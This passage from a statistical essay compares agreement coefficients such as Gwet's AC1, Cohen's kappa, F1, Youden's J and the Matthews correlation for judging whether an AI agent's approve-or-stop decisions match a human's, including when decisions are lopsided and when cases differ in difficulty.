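Xie, who favours AC1, rewrites it in terms of the prevalence index, PI, which approaches −1 when both judges approve nearly everything. With the bias index, BI, which is the difference between the two stop rates, the three coefficients become

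S = 1 − 2(1 − p_o)

AC1 = 1 − 2(1 − p_o) / (1 + PI²)

κ = 1 − 2(1 − p_o) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

The formulas differ only in what they divide the disagreements by. For AC1, the divisor ranges from 1 on a balanced stream to almost 2 on a very one-sided one. AC1 therefore lies between 2p_o − 1 and p_o, and on a one-sided stream it nearly equals p_o. The cautious agent's AC1 of 0.968 adds almost no information to its 97.0% agreement.

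When AC1 differs from raw agreement, it can score the worse agent higher. Two agents in the previous section each disagreed with the human on 300 cases, but one caught only 50 of the human's 200 stops and the other caught them all. Their kappas were 0.23 and 0.56, but their AC1 values are 0.969 and 0.968. The agent that missed three quarters of the stops has a slightly higher AC1 because it approved more cases, which makes its prevalence index more extreme.

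An agent that approves every case would pass a gate requiring an AC1 of at least 0.80 on any stream where the human stops fewer than about 17% of cases.

### The evidence in favour of AC1

The main evidence comes from Gwet's own simulations. Two simulated raters judged between 20 and 100 people, 95% of whom had a trait. Each rater guessed on a fixed share of cases by tossing a fair coin, and was right on the rest. Gwet set these shares and used them to calculate the true chance-corrected agreement. When both raters guessed on 5% of cases, AC1 was on average within 1% of the true value, while kappa was 32 to 39% too low. When one rater guessed on 20%, AC1 was 1 to 2% too low and kappa was 56 to 60% too low.

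Vach and Gerke point out that the "true" value in the simulation comes from the same model Gwet used to derive AC1, so AC1 predictably comes closest to it. The simulation shows that the approximation works when raters behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't test whether real raters behave that way.

The model does explain AC1's appeal. Two raters who guess on 10% of cases are each right 95% of the time, and their true value under Gwet's definition is 0.895 regardless of how many cases should be stopped. If half the cases should be stopped, AC1 and kappa are both 0.81. If 2% should be stopped, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is 0.25. AC1 is therefore more useful to someone who wants to know how often two raters guessed. But AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89 as the share of cases that should be stopped falls from half to 2%, even though 72% of each rater's stops are mistakes at 2%.

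*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compares the two coefficients on real diagnoses. The analysis covered four pairs of interviewers, and each pair assessed between 8 and 19 psychiatric patients for 12 personality disorders. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1, and AC1 from 0.752 to 1. For one disorder, one interviewer diagnosed one of eight patients and the other diagnosed none, which gave a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.858.

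The study recommends AC1 because it stayed close to the percentage of agreement. That supports AC1 only if the percentage was already a good measure, and the study had no independent diagnosis to check the percentage against. In 10 of its 48 tables, neither interviewer diagnosed anybody. AC1 is 1 in those tables because its p_e is 0 when all the ratings are the same. Kappa is undefined there, although the study lists it as 1.

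In a larger experiment, more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers assembled their judgements into 384 rating sessions. Because the researchers had set the lengths, they knew the correct answers and could work out how much of the agreement came from guessing. AC1 was the closest to the true reliability, with an average error of 0.09, compared with about 0.32 for kappa. Raw agreement best predicted which sessions were more reliable, explaining 84% of the variation, compared with 72% for AC1 and 31% for kappa.

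This is strong evidence against using kappa to estimate how often people guess. However, the researchers designed the task so that people would guess only between the two longest bars, which is close to the fair coin toss that Gwet assumes. The participants were also trying to answer correctly, so the experiment does not show how AC1 behaves when a rater ignores the bars.

The 2022 comparison of 11 coefficients on a million two-by-two tables, published in *Behavior Research Methods*, also favours AC1. It classes only AC1 and the G-index as true measures of agreement, and kappa as a measure of association. But it used the G-index as its benchmark. For two actions the G-index is 2p_o − 1, so the comparison mostly shows that AC1 follows raw agreement more closely than kappa does.

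Other simulations favored different coefficients depending on the benchmark they used. Tian and colleagues review one by Xu and Lorber, who judged six coefficients against three criteria of their own and ranked the G-index first and AC1 second. Grant, Button and Snook measured how closely each coefficient followed d-prime, an index of how well raters can distinguish cases that have a trait from cases that don't. They recommended kappa and phi, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The d-prime test deserves more weight when choosing a coefficient for an autonomy gate, because the agent has to tell cases apart.

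Tian and colleagues also criticize all the earlier simulations for treating raters as independent, since two raters may struggle with the same unclear scan or make the same mistake about a misleading one. Their model allows for both, and lets an unsure rater do better than a coin toss.

### Vach and Gerke's critique

Vach and Gerke first object that AC1 compares the observed agreement with an expected disagreement. Its p_e is 2π(1 − π), which is the probability that one rater stops a case and the other approves it if each independently stops a share π of cases. Scott's pi uses the expected agreement under the same assumptions, which is 1 minus AC1's p_e. For the cautious agent, p_e is 0.058 for AC1 and 0.942 for Scott's pi.

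This alone doesn't refute AC1. The same formula can have two meanings, and Gwet reached it by estimating a guessing rate. The consequences that Vach and Gerke derive are more serious. When two raters' decisions are unrelated, kappa is 0, but AC1 can be close to 1. On the invented stream, its value for an agent that ignores the cases depends on how often the agent stops them:

| Share of cases stopped at random | AC1 | Kappa |
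|---|---|---|
| 0% (always-approve) | 0.980 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.959 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.187 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.959 | 0 |

The AC1 score that means "no better than a trivial policy" therefore varies between streams, so evaluators would have to calculate it for each one, as with raw agreement.

AC1 can be high even when raters agree as little as possible. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the minimum for those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. The effect is stronger when stops are rarer. If an agent stopped 200 of the 10,000 cases but none of the 200 that the human stopped, its AC1 would be 0.958. An agent that stopped the same 200 cases as the human would score 1, only 0.042 higher.

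Xie defends AC1's tendency to rise as ratings become more one-sided, arguing that common sense leads us to expect high reliability when two "professionally qualified raters" agree closely. This argument relies on knowing, from outside the table of ratings, that the raters are qualified. It may be sound when we know that, but it doesn't carry over to an AI agent whose qualifications we are still testing.

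Vach and Gerke conclude that AC1 is not a substitute for kappa. They say researchers should not apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1 or pool the two coefficients in one analysis. They leave open whether AC1 could be used separately, with its own scale of interpretation.

### Yule's Y

Another coefficient reduces the effect of prevalence without rewarding trivial policies in the same way. The statistician Udny Yule proposed Y in 1912 as a measure of association:

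Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

Tian and colleagues note that later researchers recommended Yule's Y for measuring agreement because extreme prevalence affects it less than it affects kappa. This is because Y depends only on ad/bc, which equals (a/b) × (d/c). Among the cases the human stopped, a/b is the ratio of those the agent also stopped to those it missed. Among the cases the human approved, d/c is the ratio of those the agent also approved to those it stopped. If both ratios stay the same, Y does not change when the human stops cases more or less often.

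Y is 0 for random-stop, 0.83 for the cautious agent and 0.85 for the lenient one. But it can't be the only test in a gate, because it equals 1 whenever the agent makes only one kind of error. An agent that stopped all 200 of the human's cases and 300 others would score 1, because it missed nothing.

Y is also undefined for always-approve, since a and c are both 0. The usual remedy for empty cells is to add 0.5 to each count. This gives always-approve a Y of 0.75, because it in effect adds one case that the agent stopped, split equally between the human's 200 stops and 9,800 approvals.

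### Why studies of AI use these coefficients

Researchers studying AI usually turn to AC1 or AC2 when another coefficient is low or they expect it to be. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, two psychiatrically trained raters checked human-written and AI-written reports against a long list of yes-or-no items. The study used kappa as its main measure, but added raw agreement and AC1 because some items were so sparse or one-sided that kappa would be sensitive to prevalence.

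*Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines* had raters score models' answers about a thyroid cancer on a five-point scale. It first used the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers, and got low values of 0.34 to 0.44. Most scores lay between 3.7 and 4.6, so the study also calculated AC2, which was 0.61 to 0.73.

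The two coefficients differ most on the relevance of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, where the intraclass correlation was 0.00 and AC2 was 0.81. Both can be right because the raters gave similar scores, but those scores did not reliably distinguish more relevant answers from less relevant ones. The AC2 value supports the claim that raters generally thought the answers relevant, but it would not justify relying on the same raters to pick out the few irrelevant ones.

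The choice of coefficient can also change which raters look most consistent. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets p_e at one over the number of options as S does, and with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the marginals. Agreement was generally modest by Randolph's kappa and generally poor by alpha. Physicians generally scored at least as high as the other groups on Randolph's kappa, while health equity experts generally scored at least as high as the others on alpha. An organization choosing reviewers to set the standard for an agent could pick a different group depending on the coefficient.

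### Reproducible labels and telling cases apart

Much of the dispute over AC1 comes from treating two questions as one. A researcher who has collected labels may want to know whether another qualified person would have given the same ones. An organization testing an agent wants to know whether the agent stops the cases a person would stop and approves the rest.

AC1 can help with the question about labels if the raters are known to be competent and their occasional guesses are roughly like coin tosses. It then estimates how often they would agree, excluding chance agreements. When one label dominates, AC1 is very close to raw agreement, which is easier to explain and needs no assumptions about guessing. AC1 provides more information beyond raw agreement when the labels are fairly balanced, because the correction is larger.

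AC1 cannot show whether an agent tells cases apart. It is higher for always-approve, which treats every case the same, than for the cautious agent, which does tell them apart. Collecting more cases would not change this, because these are the values AC1 would approach in an unlimited trial. An organization that reports AC1 because its readers expect it should at least report the value for always-approve beside it.

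A high AC1 mainly reflects agreement on the common label. In Gwet's example, AC1 is 0.94 even though the two raters never agreed on a "no", so someone looking for people without the trait could not rely on any of the "no" answers.

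## Measuring agreement on the rare decision itself

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed resolving kappa's paradoxes by reporting agreement on each decision separately. In Gwet's example of 125 people, 97% of "yes" answers matched the other rater's answer, but none of the "no" answers did.

### Positive and negative agreement

Positive agreement is agreement on stops alone. Pool every stop that either judge made, and find the share that the other judge made too. A shared stop appears in the pool twice, once for each judge, so

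positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Negative agreement does the same for approvals:

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

| Agent | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-approve | 0 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Random-stop | 0.02 | 0.980 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.985 | 0.486 |
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.992 | 0.492 |

The human and the cautious agent made 600 stops between them, and 300 matched (150 on each side). The human and the lenient agent made 320 stops, and 160 matched. Both agents score 0.50. Negative agreement helps little here, because it is at least 0.98 for all four agents and higher for always-approve than for the cautious agent.

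*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) points out that raw agreement is a weighted average of positive and negative agreement. The weights are the average shares of stops and approvals, which are 3% and 97% for the cautious agent.

A positive agreement of 0.50 on a rare decision can be well above chance, though some authors treat it as roughly what a coin toss would give. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* suggests that raters who neither agree nor disagree should score about 0.5, and rescales the measure so that 0.5 becomes 0. The cautious and lenient agents would then both score 0. Vanbelle and colleagues repeat a similar rule for the Jaccard coefficient, a/(a + b + c), under which a score of 0.5 or less is no better than a fair coin. Both agents score 0.33 on this coefficient, but an agent that tossed a coin would stop about 5,000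 of the 10,000 cases, share about 100 stops with the human, and score 0.02.

The positive agreement an agent can reach without skill depends on how often the human stops. If the human stops a share q of cases, an agent that stops everything scores 2q/(1 + q). That is 0.04 when the human stops 2% of cases and 0.67 when the human stops half. A score of 0.50 is therefore strong evidence of skill on the invented stream, but on a balanced stream it is lower than the score for stopping everything.

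### The F1 score and the limit of kappa

Machine-learning researchers know positive agreement as the F1 score. They define it as the harmonic mean of precision, a/(a + c), which is the share of the agent's stops that the human also made, and recall, a/(a + b), which is the share of the human's stops that the agent also made. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

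2 / [(a + c)/a + (a + b)/a] = 2a / (2a + b + c)

The formula for F1 doesn't include the shared approvals, d, so it can be used when nobody can count them. For example, if a person and an agent each mark suspicious passages in a long contract, there is no definite number of passages that both left unmarked, and kappa can't be computed without that number.

Hripcsak and Rothschild showed in 2005 that leaving out d makes little difference when d is very large, because kappa then approaches F1. To see this, divide the top and bottom of the formula for kappa by d:

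κ = 2(a − bc/d) / [(a + b)(1 + b/d) + (a + c)(1 + c/d)]

If a, b and c stay fixed while d grows without limit, every term divided by d shrinks to 0 and kappa approaches 2a/(2a + b + c). With the cautious agent's other three counts unchanged, kappa is 0.383 at 955 shared approvals, 0.486 at 9,550 and 0.499 at 95,500.

Adding only cases that both raters approve therefore raises kappa. For the two 95% accurate raters, kappa fell as stops became rarer only because they needlessly stopped some of the added good cases.

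There is another way to see the connection. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative than Cohen's kappa*, note that correcting F1 for chance gives kappa, just as correcting raw agreement does. Independent judges with the same stop rates as the human and the cautious agent would have an expected F1 of 0.027, and

(0.50 − 0.027) / (1 − 0.027) = 0.486

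On a very skewed stream the correction is small, so a kappa of 0.49 means that the other judge matched roughly half of all the stops. That is more useful to a manager than the label "moderate". This interpretation fails on less skewed streams. In the table rebuilt from Utah's prescribing pilot, where physicians stopped about a quarter of cases, F1 is 0.72 but kappa is 0.61.

### Taking the human's decisions as the reference

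Like kappa, F1 treats the two judges alike. Taking the human's decisions as the reference, mistakes included, separates the two kinds of error:

- Sensitivity, another name for recall, is a/(a + b), the share of the human's stops that the agent also made.
- Specificity is d/(c + d), the share of the human's approvals that the agent also approved.
- Precision, as before, is a/(a + c).

Researchers often combine these into one figure. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks agents in the same order as J. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is another name for phi, the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no decisions:

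MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

| Agent | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | J | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-approve | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Random-stop | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.75 | 0.974 | 0.375 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.518 |
| Lenient | 0.40 | 0.996 | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.509 |

Sensitivity and J clearly separate the cautious agent from the lenient one. F1 doesn't, because the cautious agent's higher sensitivity exactly offsets its lower precision. J uses specificity, which compares needless stops with the cases the human approved, while F1 uses precision, which compares them with all the agent's stops. The cautious agent's 250 needless stops are only 2.6% of the approved cases but 62.5% of its stops.

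J therefore gives missed stops far more weight than kappa does. On this stream, one missed stop lowers J by 1/200 and one needless stop lowers it by 1/9,800, so a missed stop counts as much as 49 needless ones, compared with about three under kappa. The ratio is 49 because the human approved 49 cases for each one they stopped.

W. J. Youden proposed J for diagnostic tests in 1950, but it is the same as Peirce's 1884 score for Finley's forecasts. Peirce's score treats the forecasts as a mixture of infallible and random ones. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) illustrates the same idea with three students who have not studied for a yes-or-no exam. They copy 25%, 50% and 75% of the correct answers and guess the rest. J recovers the share each student copied, however many of the correct answers are "yes" and however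 often the student guesses "yes". MCC can differ from that share when the proportion of correct answers that are "yes" differs from the proportion of guesses that are "yes".

### When J flatters an agent

Suppose a fifth agent, the sweeping agent, stops all 200 cases that the human stopped and 2,000 others. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.80, so its J is 0.80, higher than the cautious agent's 0.72. But ten of every eleven of its stops are needless, and its F1 is 0.17, its kappa 0.13 and its MCC 0.27.

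Chicco and colleagues give a more extreme example, a medical test that finds 100 of 101 sick people and wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones. J is 0.94, yet only 2% of the people it flags are sick, and MCC is 0.136. The test is still useful, because a positive result makes illness 19 times as likely as before and a negative result almost rules it out. Whether a J of 0.94 overstates the test's value depends on what follows a positive result. As a first filter before a better test, it would spare about 95% of people further examination. If each positive result led directly to treatment, the test would be a very bad guide, because about 98% of the people treated would be healthy.

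The same paper gives a formula linking the two measures. If the human stops a share h of cases and the agent stops a share g,

MCC = J × √[h(1 − h)] / √[g(1 − g)]

When the human and the agent each stop in less than half of cases, the agent's MCC is lower than its J if it stops more often than the human, and higher if it stops less often. The cautious agent has a J of 0.72 and an MCC of 0.518, while the lenient agent has a J of 0.40 and an MCC of 0.509. The cautious agent scores slightly higher than the lenient one on MCC but slightly lower on kappa.

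### The argument for balanced accuracy

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should choose model judges by balanced accuracy. A model judge is a language model that labels other models' answers, for example by whether they break a safety rule. Developers use the labels to compare how often different models break the rule. To choose a judge, they first test the candidates on a "golden set" of answers whose correct labels they know.

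The argument starts from how a judge's errors distort the rate it reports. If a model truly breaks the rule in a share x of its answers, the judge will on average report

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The reported gap between two models' rates equals the true gap multiplied by the judge's J, so a J of 0.72 shrinks a true gap of 10 percentage points to 7.2. Collot and colleagues conclude that a judge with a higher J gives a stronger and more reliable signal. They recommend reporting balanced accuracy because its scale from 0 to 1 is more familiar.

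They support this with two cases from private data and a simulation. In the first case, 8.3% of 1,000 answers broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations with a specificity of 0.85, and Judge B caught 57% with a specificity of 0.92. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, while B has the higher accuracy and F1. The paper calls A the correct choice, but its evidence for this is A's higher balanced accuracy. The published rates imply that A catches 16 more violations than B but also raises 64 more false alarms. A safety team might well accept that trade-off, but the data are not enough to establish that it should.

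The simulation's independent test of success is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of models that a judge puts in the right order. In each of 100,000 rounds, the researchers created three judges and five models, with the models' true violation rates ranging from 1% to 50%. They then checked how often each measure picked the judge with the highest ranking accuracy. The last column shows the average loss in ranking accuracy.

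| Measure used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (the mean of positive and negative agreement) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when violations were rare in the golden set. The loss from using accuracy was more than twice as large for sets in which 0.5 to 5% of answers were violations as for balanced sets.

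The simulation is good evidence against choosing a judge by accuracy or F1, but weaker evidence for choosing balanced accuracy over kappa or MCC, because it included neither of those two. The simulated judges were also unrealistic, because the researchers drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate uniformly from 0 to 1. About half the judges therefore flagged good answers more often than bad ones. Real candidates are rarely that poor, and telling two decent judges apart is harder than telling a decent judge from a poor one.

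The paper's second case shows that J doesn't account for how much a judge's counts vary from sample to sample. Of 1,000 answers, 200 broke a formatting rule. Judge A caught 50 of them and raised 20 false alarms, while Judge B caught 40 and raised none. J is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B, so the paper ranks A higher. Suppose the judges then compare two new models that break the rule in 15% and 25% of their answers, using 200 answers from each. On average, A would flag 11.75 and 16.25 answers, and B would flag 6 and 10. A's gap is slightly larger, but its counts also vary more. By a normal approximation that splits ties evenly, B would put the models in the right order about 85% of the time and A about 81%.

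MCC predicts this result, at 0.41 for B and 0.35 for A. J measures how much of the true gap between models appears in a judge's counts on average, but it doesn't account for random variation in those counts. That variation is proportional to √[g(1 − g)], where g is the share of answers the judge flags, and MCC divides J by this quantity. So when models have similar violation rates, the judge with the higher MCC at about those rates is more likely to rank them correctly.

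False alarms also matter less when a judge is used to compare models than when an agent works through a stream of decisions. A judge's false alarms raise both models' rates by almost the same amount and largely cancel out, whereas each needless stop by an agent holds up a real case. Collot and colleagues themselves warn that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and advise readers to look at the full table as well.

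### Does chance matter once the truth is known?

Correcting for chance can still matter when the truth is known, because counting errors doesn't show how few a trivial policy would make, which was Gilbert's point about Finley's forecasts. Collot and colleagues consider the correction irrelevant in that case, which is partly why they reject kappa, Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha for choosing judges.

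J is itself corrected for chance. Any policy that ignores the case has an expected balanced accuracy of one half. Using balanced accuracy in place of p_o in the general formula, with p_e set to one half, gives

(balanced accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = J

In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) lists five properties that a measure might have and shows that balanced accuracy has all five. One is chance correction, and another is that the score stays the same when one class becomes more common, provided the classifier's error rates within each class do not change.

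That second property is the main difference between J and kappa. The two are equal when the human stops exactly half the cases, so J is the kappa an agent would get on a balanced stream with the same sensitivity and specificity. For the cautious agent, that would be 0.72 instead of 0.486. Collot and colleagues have a stronger argument when they object that kappa changes with the share of violations in the golden set, since that share often reflects how someone collected the examples.

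J loses this advantage when the reference contains mistakes. Measured against the reviewer who errs on 3% of cases of each kind, an agent that never errs has a J of 0.94 when half the cases deserve stopping, but only 0.40 when 2% do. The lenient agent, which misses most of the human's stops, also has a J of 0.40. On most decision streams the reference is a person's judgement, so J can depend heavily on the stop rate.

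### The case for kappa or the Matthews correlation

Some researchers who compare classifiers prefer MCC to both J and kappa. For this purpose, their case against kappa is weaker than their case against J. In *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, Delgado and Tibau (2019) construct examples in which a classifier gets worse while its kappa rises. In one, the classifier is right about one stop and one approval, and makes five needless stops. When missed stops increase from 5 to 50, kappa rises from −0.67 to −0.19, while MCC falls from −0.67 to −0.81.

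The example is correct, but both kappas are far below zero, as in the paper's other two-action examples of this reversal. An autonomy gate that requires a clearly positive kappa would reject the classifier either way. Chicco and colleagues also found that kappa and MCC conflict mainly when they are negative. When both are positive, MCC is at least as high as kappa, and the two are equal if the agent misses as many necessary stops as it makes needless ones. Delgado and Tibau calculate that the gap is at most about 0.13 for a classifier that makes only one kind of error. The sweeping agent's gap is close to that maximum, with an MCC of 0.27 and a kappa of 0.13.

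The case for MCC over J is stronger. A high MCC requires high sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of the agent's approvals that were right). A high J guarantees high sensitivity and specificity but only one of the other two, and when stops are rare, precision can still be low.

The 2021 comparison of MCC with balanced accuracy also makes exceptions, recommending J for comparing results from different datasets, for measuring how far a classifier is from random guessing, and for test sets whose stop rate does not match real use. In one example, classifier A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 on a balanced dataset, and classifier B has 0.8 for both on a dataset where 5% of cases are positive. B is better on both measures, but its MCC is 0.3 and A's is 0.4. J ranks them correctly, with 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A.

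The last exception matters for trials that add extra stops to get enough of them. If the cautious agent faced 1,000 cases that the human stopped and 1,000 that the human approved, it would make about 750 correct stops and 26 needless ones. Its sensitivity, specificity and J would be the same as before, provided the added cases were typical of their kind. But its precision would be 97%, compared with 37.5% on the live stream. Anyone using such a test set has to recalculate precision at the live stop rate:

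precision = sensitivity × h / [sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)]

Recent studies of model judges often report several of these measures together. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of errors that models make when describing satellite and aerial images, gives accuracy, kappa and MCC for each of three judges. It compares each judge with the label the other two agree on, and leaves out cases where those two disagree. The omitted cases are probably harder, so all three figures may be too high.

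The choice of measure can also change how an agent behaves. Many agents produce a risk score and stop cases that score above a chosen cut-off. Collot and colleagues recommend the cut-off with the highest J. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) instead chooses the cut-off with the highest MCC, then tests the judge on different data. If the cautious and sweeping agents were one model with two cut-offs, J would be higher for the sweeping setting (0.80 against 0.72) and MCC for the cautious one (0.52 against 0.27). The sweeping setting would catch the 50 human stops that the cautious one misses, but reviewers would have to check 2,200 stopped cases instead of 400.

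## When easy cases hide disagreement on hard ones

Every measure so far uses only the four counts of the agreement table, which don't show how difficult the cases were. Suppose an agent and a human decide another 10,000 cases. They agree on all 9,000 obvious approvals and all 500 obvious stops. The other 500 cases are hard, and on these each chooses as if by tossing a coin.

| Group | Both stop | Missed | Needless | Both approve | Raw agreement | Kappa |
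|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious (9,500) | 500 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 100% | 1 |
| Hard (500) | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 50% | 0 |
| All (10,000) | 625 | 125 | 125 | 9,125 | 97.5% | 0.82 |

The agent's decisions on the hard cases have no relation to the human's, yet the agreement statistics over all cases are high. The agent and the human each stop 7.5% of all cases. Independent judges with that stop rate would disagree on about 1,388 cases. These two disagree on 250, so kappa is 1 − 250/1,388, or 0.82, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. F1 is 0.83, J and MCC are both 0.82, and AC1 is 0.97.

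Kappa rightly shows that the agent can tell obvious stops from obvious approvals. It corrects for the dominance of approvals, but not for how easy the obvious cases are. If those cases were 4,750 approvals and 4,750 stops, no action would dominate, but kappa would rise to 0.95 with the hard cases unchanged.

The totals can also hide disagreement on easy cases. Suppose the human stops 250 of the 500 hard cases, and a second agent matches the human on all of them but misses 125 obvious stops and needlessly stops 125 obvious approvals. Its four totals are the same as the first agent's, so all its coefficients are too. The first agent should leave the hard cases to a person, while the second probably has a fault that an engineer can find.

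A kappa of 0 on the hard cases may not be the agent's fault. The human is tossing a coin as well, so no agent could match more than half of those decisions on average. A second person should decide the same cases. If the two people also agree no better than chance, the organization needs to clarify its rules before looking for a better agent.

### Splitting the cases by difficulty

The remedy is to sort the cases by difficulty and report a separate table for each group, allowing for the fact that the hard group may be small. Obvious stops and obvious approvals belong in the same group, because kappa is undefined for either alone. Whoever runs the trial should decide how to measure difficulty before comparing the agent with the human.

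One measure of difficulty is disagreement among other people. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation, treats the quarter of comments on which annotators' ratings varied most as the hard ones. This takes several people per case, because people can agree on a hard case by luck. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, assumes that annotators toss coins on hard cases and estimates how many of the agreed cases are hard. With fair coins, two people agree on half of the hard cases, and all five people in a group of five agree on one in 16. In the worked example, disagreement between two outside reviewers would identify only 250 of the 500 hard cases. The other 250 would be grouped with the obvious ones, and agreement in that group would be 98.7%.

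Decision time is easier to collect, because most systems already record it. But a reviewer may take longer just because the document is long or something interrupted them, and may decide quickly because they approved by reflex. Comparing times within one type of case removes some of this noise.

Another option is to count cases as routine if a written policy or a filter settles them, and as hard otherwise. The organization can sort new cases this way before anyone decides them, but a rule can cover a case and still get it wrong. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove posts and comments in 24 Reddit communities. In one community, a filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched the banned string "tren".

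Different measures of difficulty can pick out different cases. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) defined the difficulty of medical texts in its training data by how well crowd workers' annotations matched those of a predictive model. That measure correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 with agreement among the annotators. A trial that reports results for "hard cases" should therefore say how it measured difficulty.

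Evaluators can also group cases by content without deciding in advance which group is hard. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) grouped pairs of search queries and passages by meaning before adding the labels that people and language models had given them. People and GPT-4o disagreed more on pairs within the groups than on pairs that fitted no group, the opposite of what Mohtadi and Demartini expected. They measured agreement with AC1, which rises when one label dominates, so some of the differences between groups may come from their mix of labels.

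### Keeping the agent's answers out of the definition

If an evaluation defines hard cases as those the agent got wrong, agreement will be 100% on the easy cases and 0% on the hard ones for every agent, including one that always approves.

Using the agent's confidence to identify hard cases is less obviously circular, but it counts a case as easy when the agent is confident and wrong. Suppose the first agent in the worked example reports low confidence on only 100 of the 500 hard cases. The other 400 then count as easy, agreement on the easy cases is still 98%, and hard cases appear to make up 1% of the stream instead of 5%. Each agent would also have its own set of hard cases, so nobody could compare two agents on them. Confidence may also fail to identify the disputed cases. In *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support system for supercomputer users, a model and a set of rules each assigned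 causes to failures. The model's confidence was often highest where it agreed with the rules.

When human coders are scarce, disagreement among other models is a better substitute for disagreement among people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three human coders label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement among the models on a scale from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 is an even split. In the seven studies where the human coders were more consistent, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts the coders agreed about and 0.250 on texts they disagreed about. The agent under test should not be one of the models, because its own mistakes would then affect which cases count as hard.

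The definition of "easy" should also exclude the decisions of the person who serves as the standard. If a case counts as easy only when this person and two colleagues all agreed, the easy group leaves out every case on which this person alone made a mistake. The agent's agreement with this person on easy cases will then look better than it is.

### Contested and routine cases in recent studies

Nakamura and colleagues avoided that problem by setting aside one coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and compared each model with the coder they had set aside. In the more consistent studies, the models agreed with that coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the less consistent studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

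Because there were only two labels, the third coder's label was the majority label whenever the other two coders split. The models therefore gave the majority label on about two thirds of the ambiguous texts, compared with half for a coin toss. They showed some skill, but far less than the figures for clear texts suggest. Part of the difficulty came from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified them for one study, Krippendorff's alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders.

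Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found a similar gradient in ratings of chatbot replies. A model judge that answered yes or no matched the most common human rating 93% of the time when all five annotators agreed, 80% when three or four did, and 75.5% when only two did. Part of the drop may reflect a less reliable standard on contested replies, because the same annotators' ratings determined both how difficult a reply was and which answer counted as correct.

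The Reddit study is closer to the work of an agent that approves or stops. Alipour and colleagues counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on it, and treated the last action as correct. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. The researchers tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, with as many approvals as removals in each half. They scored the models by macro-F1, the mean of positive and negative agreement. A coin toss would score 0.50 on a balanced sample.

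| Cases | Llama 70B | Gemini Flash | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Disputed, bot involved | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Undisputed, bot involved | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

On cases that human moderators disputed among themselves, the models did no better than guessing. But a dispute did not always mean a hard case. In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. The models did almost as well on disputes involving bots as on undisputed human decisions. They did much worse on bot decisions that nobody had disputed, perhaps because nobody had checked some of them. Using past disputes to measure difficulty therefore requires separating real differences of judgement from corrections of a crude filter.

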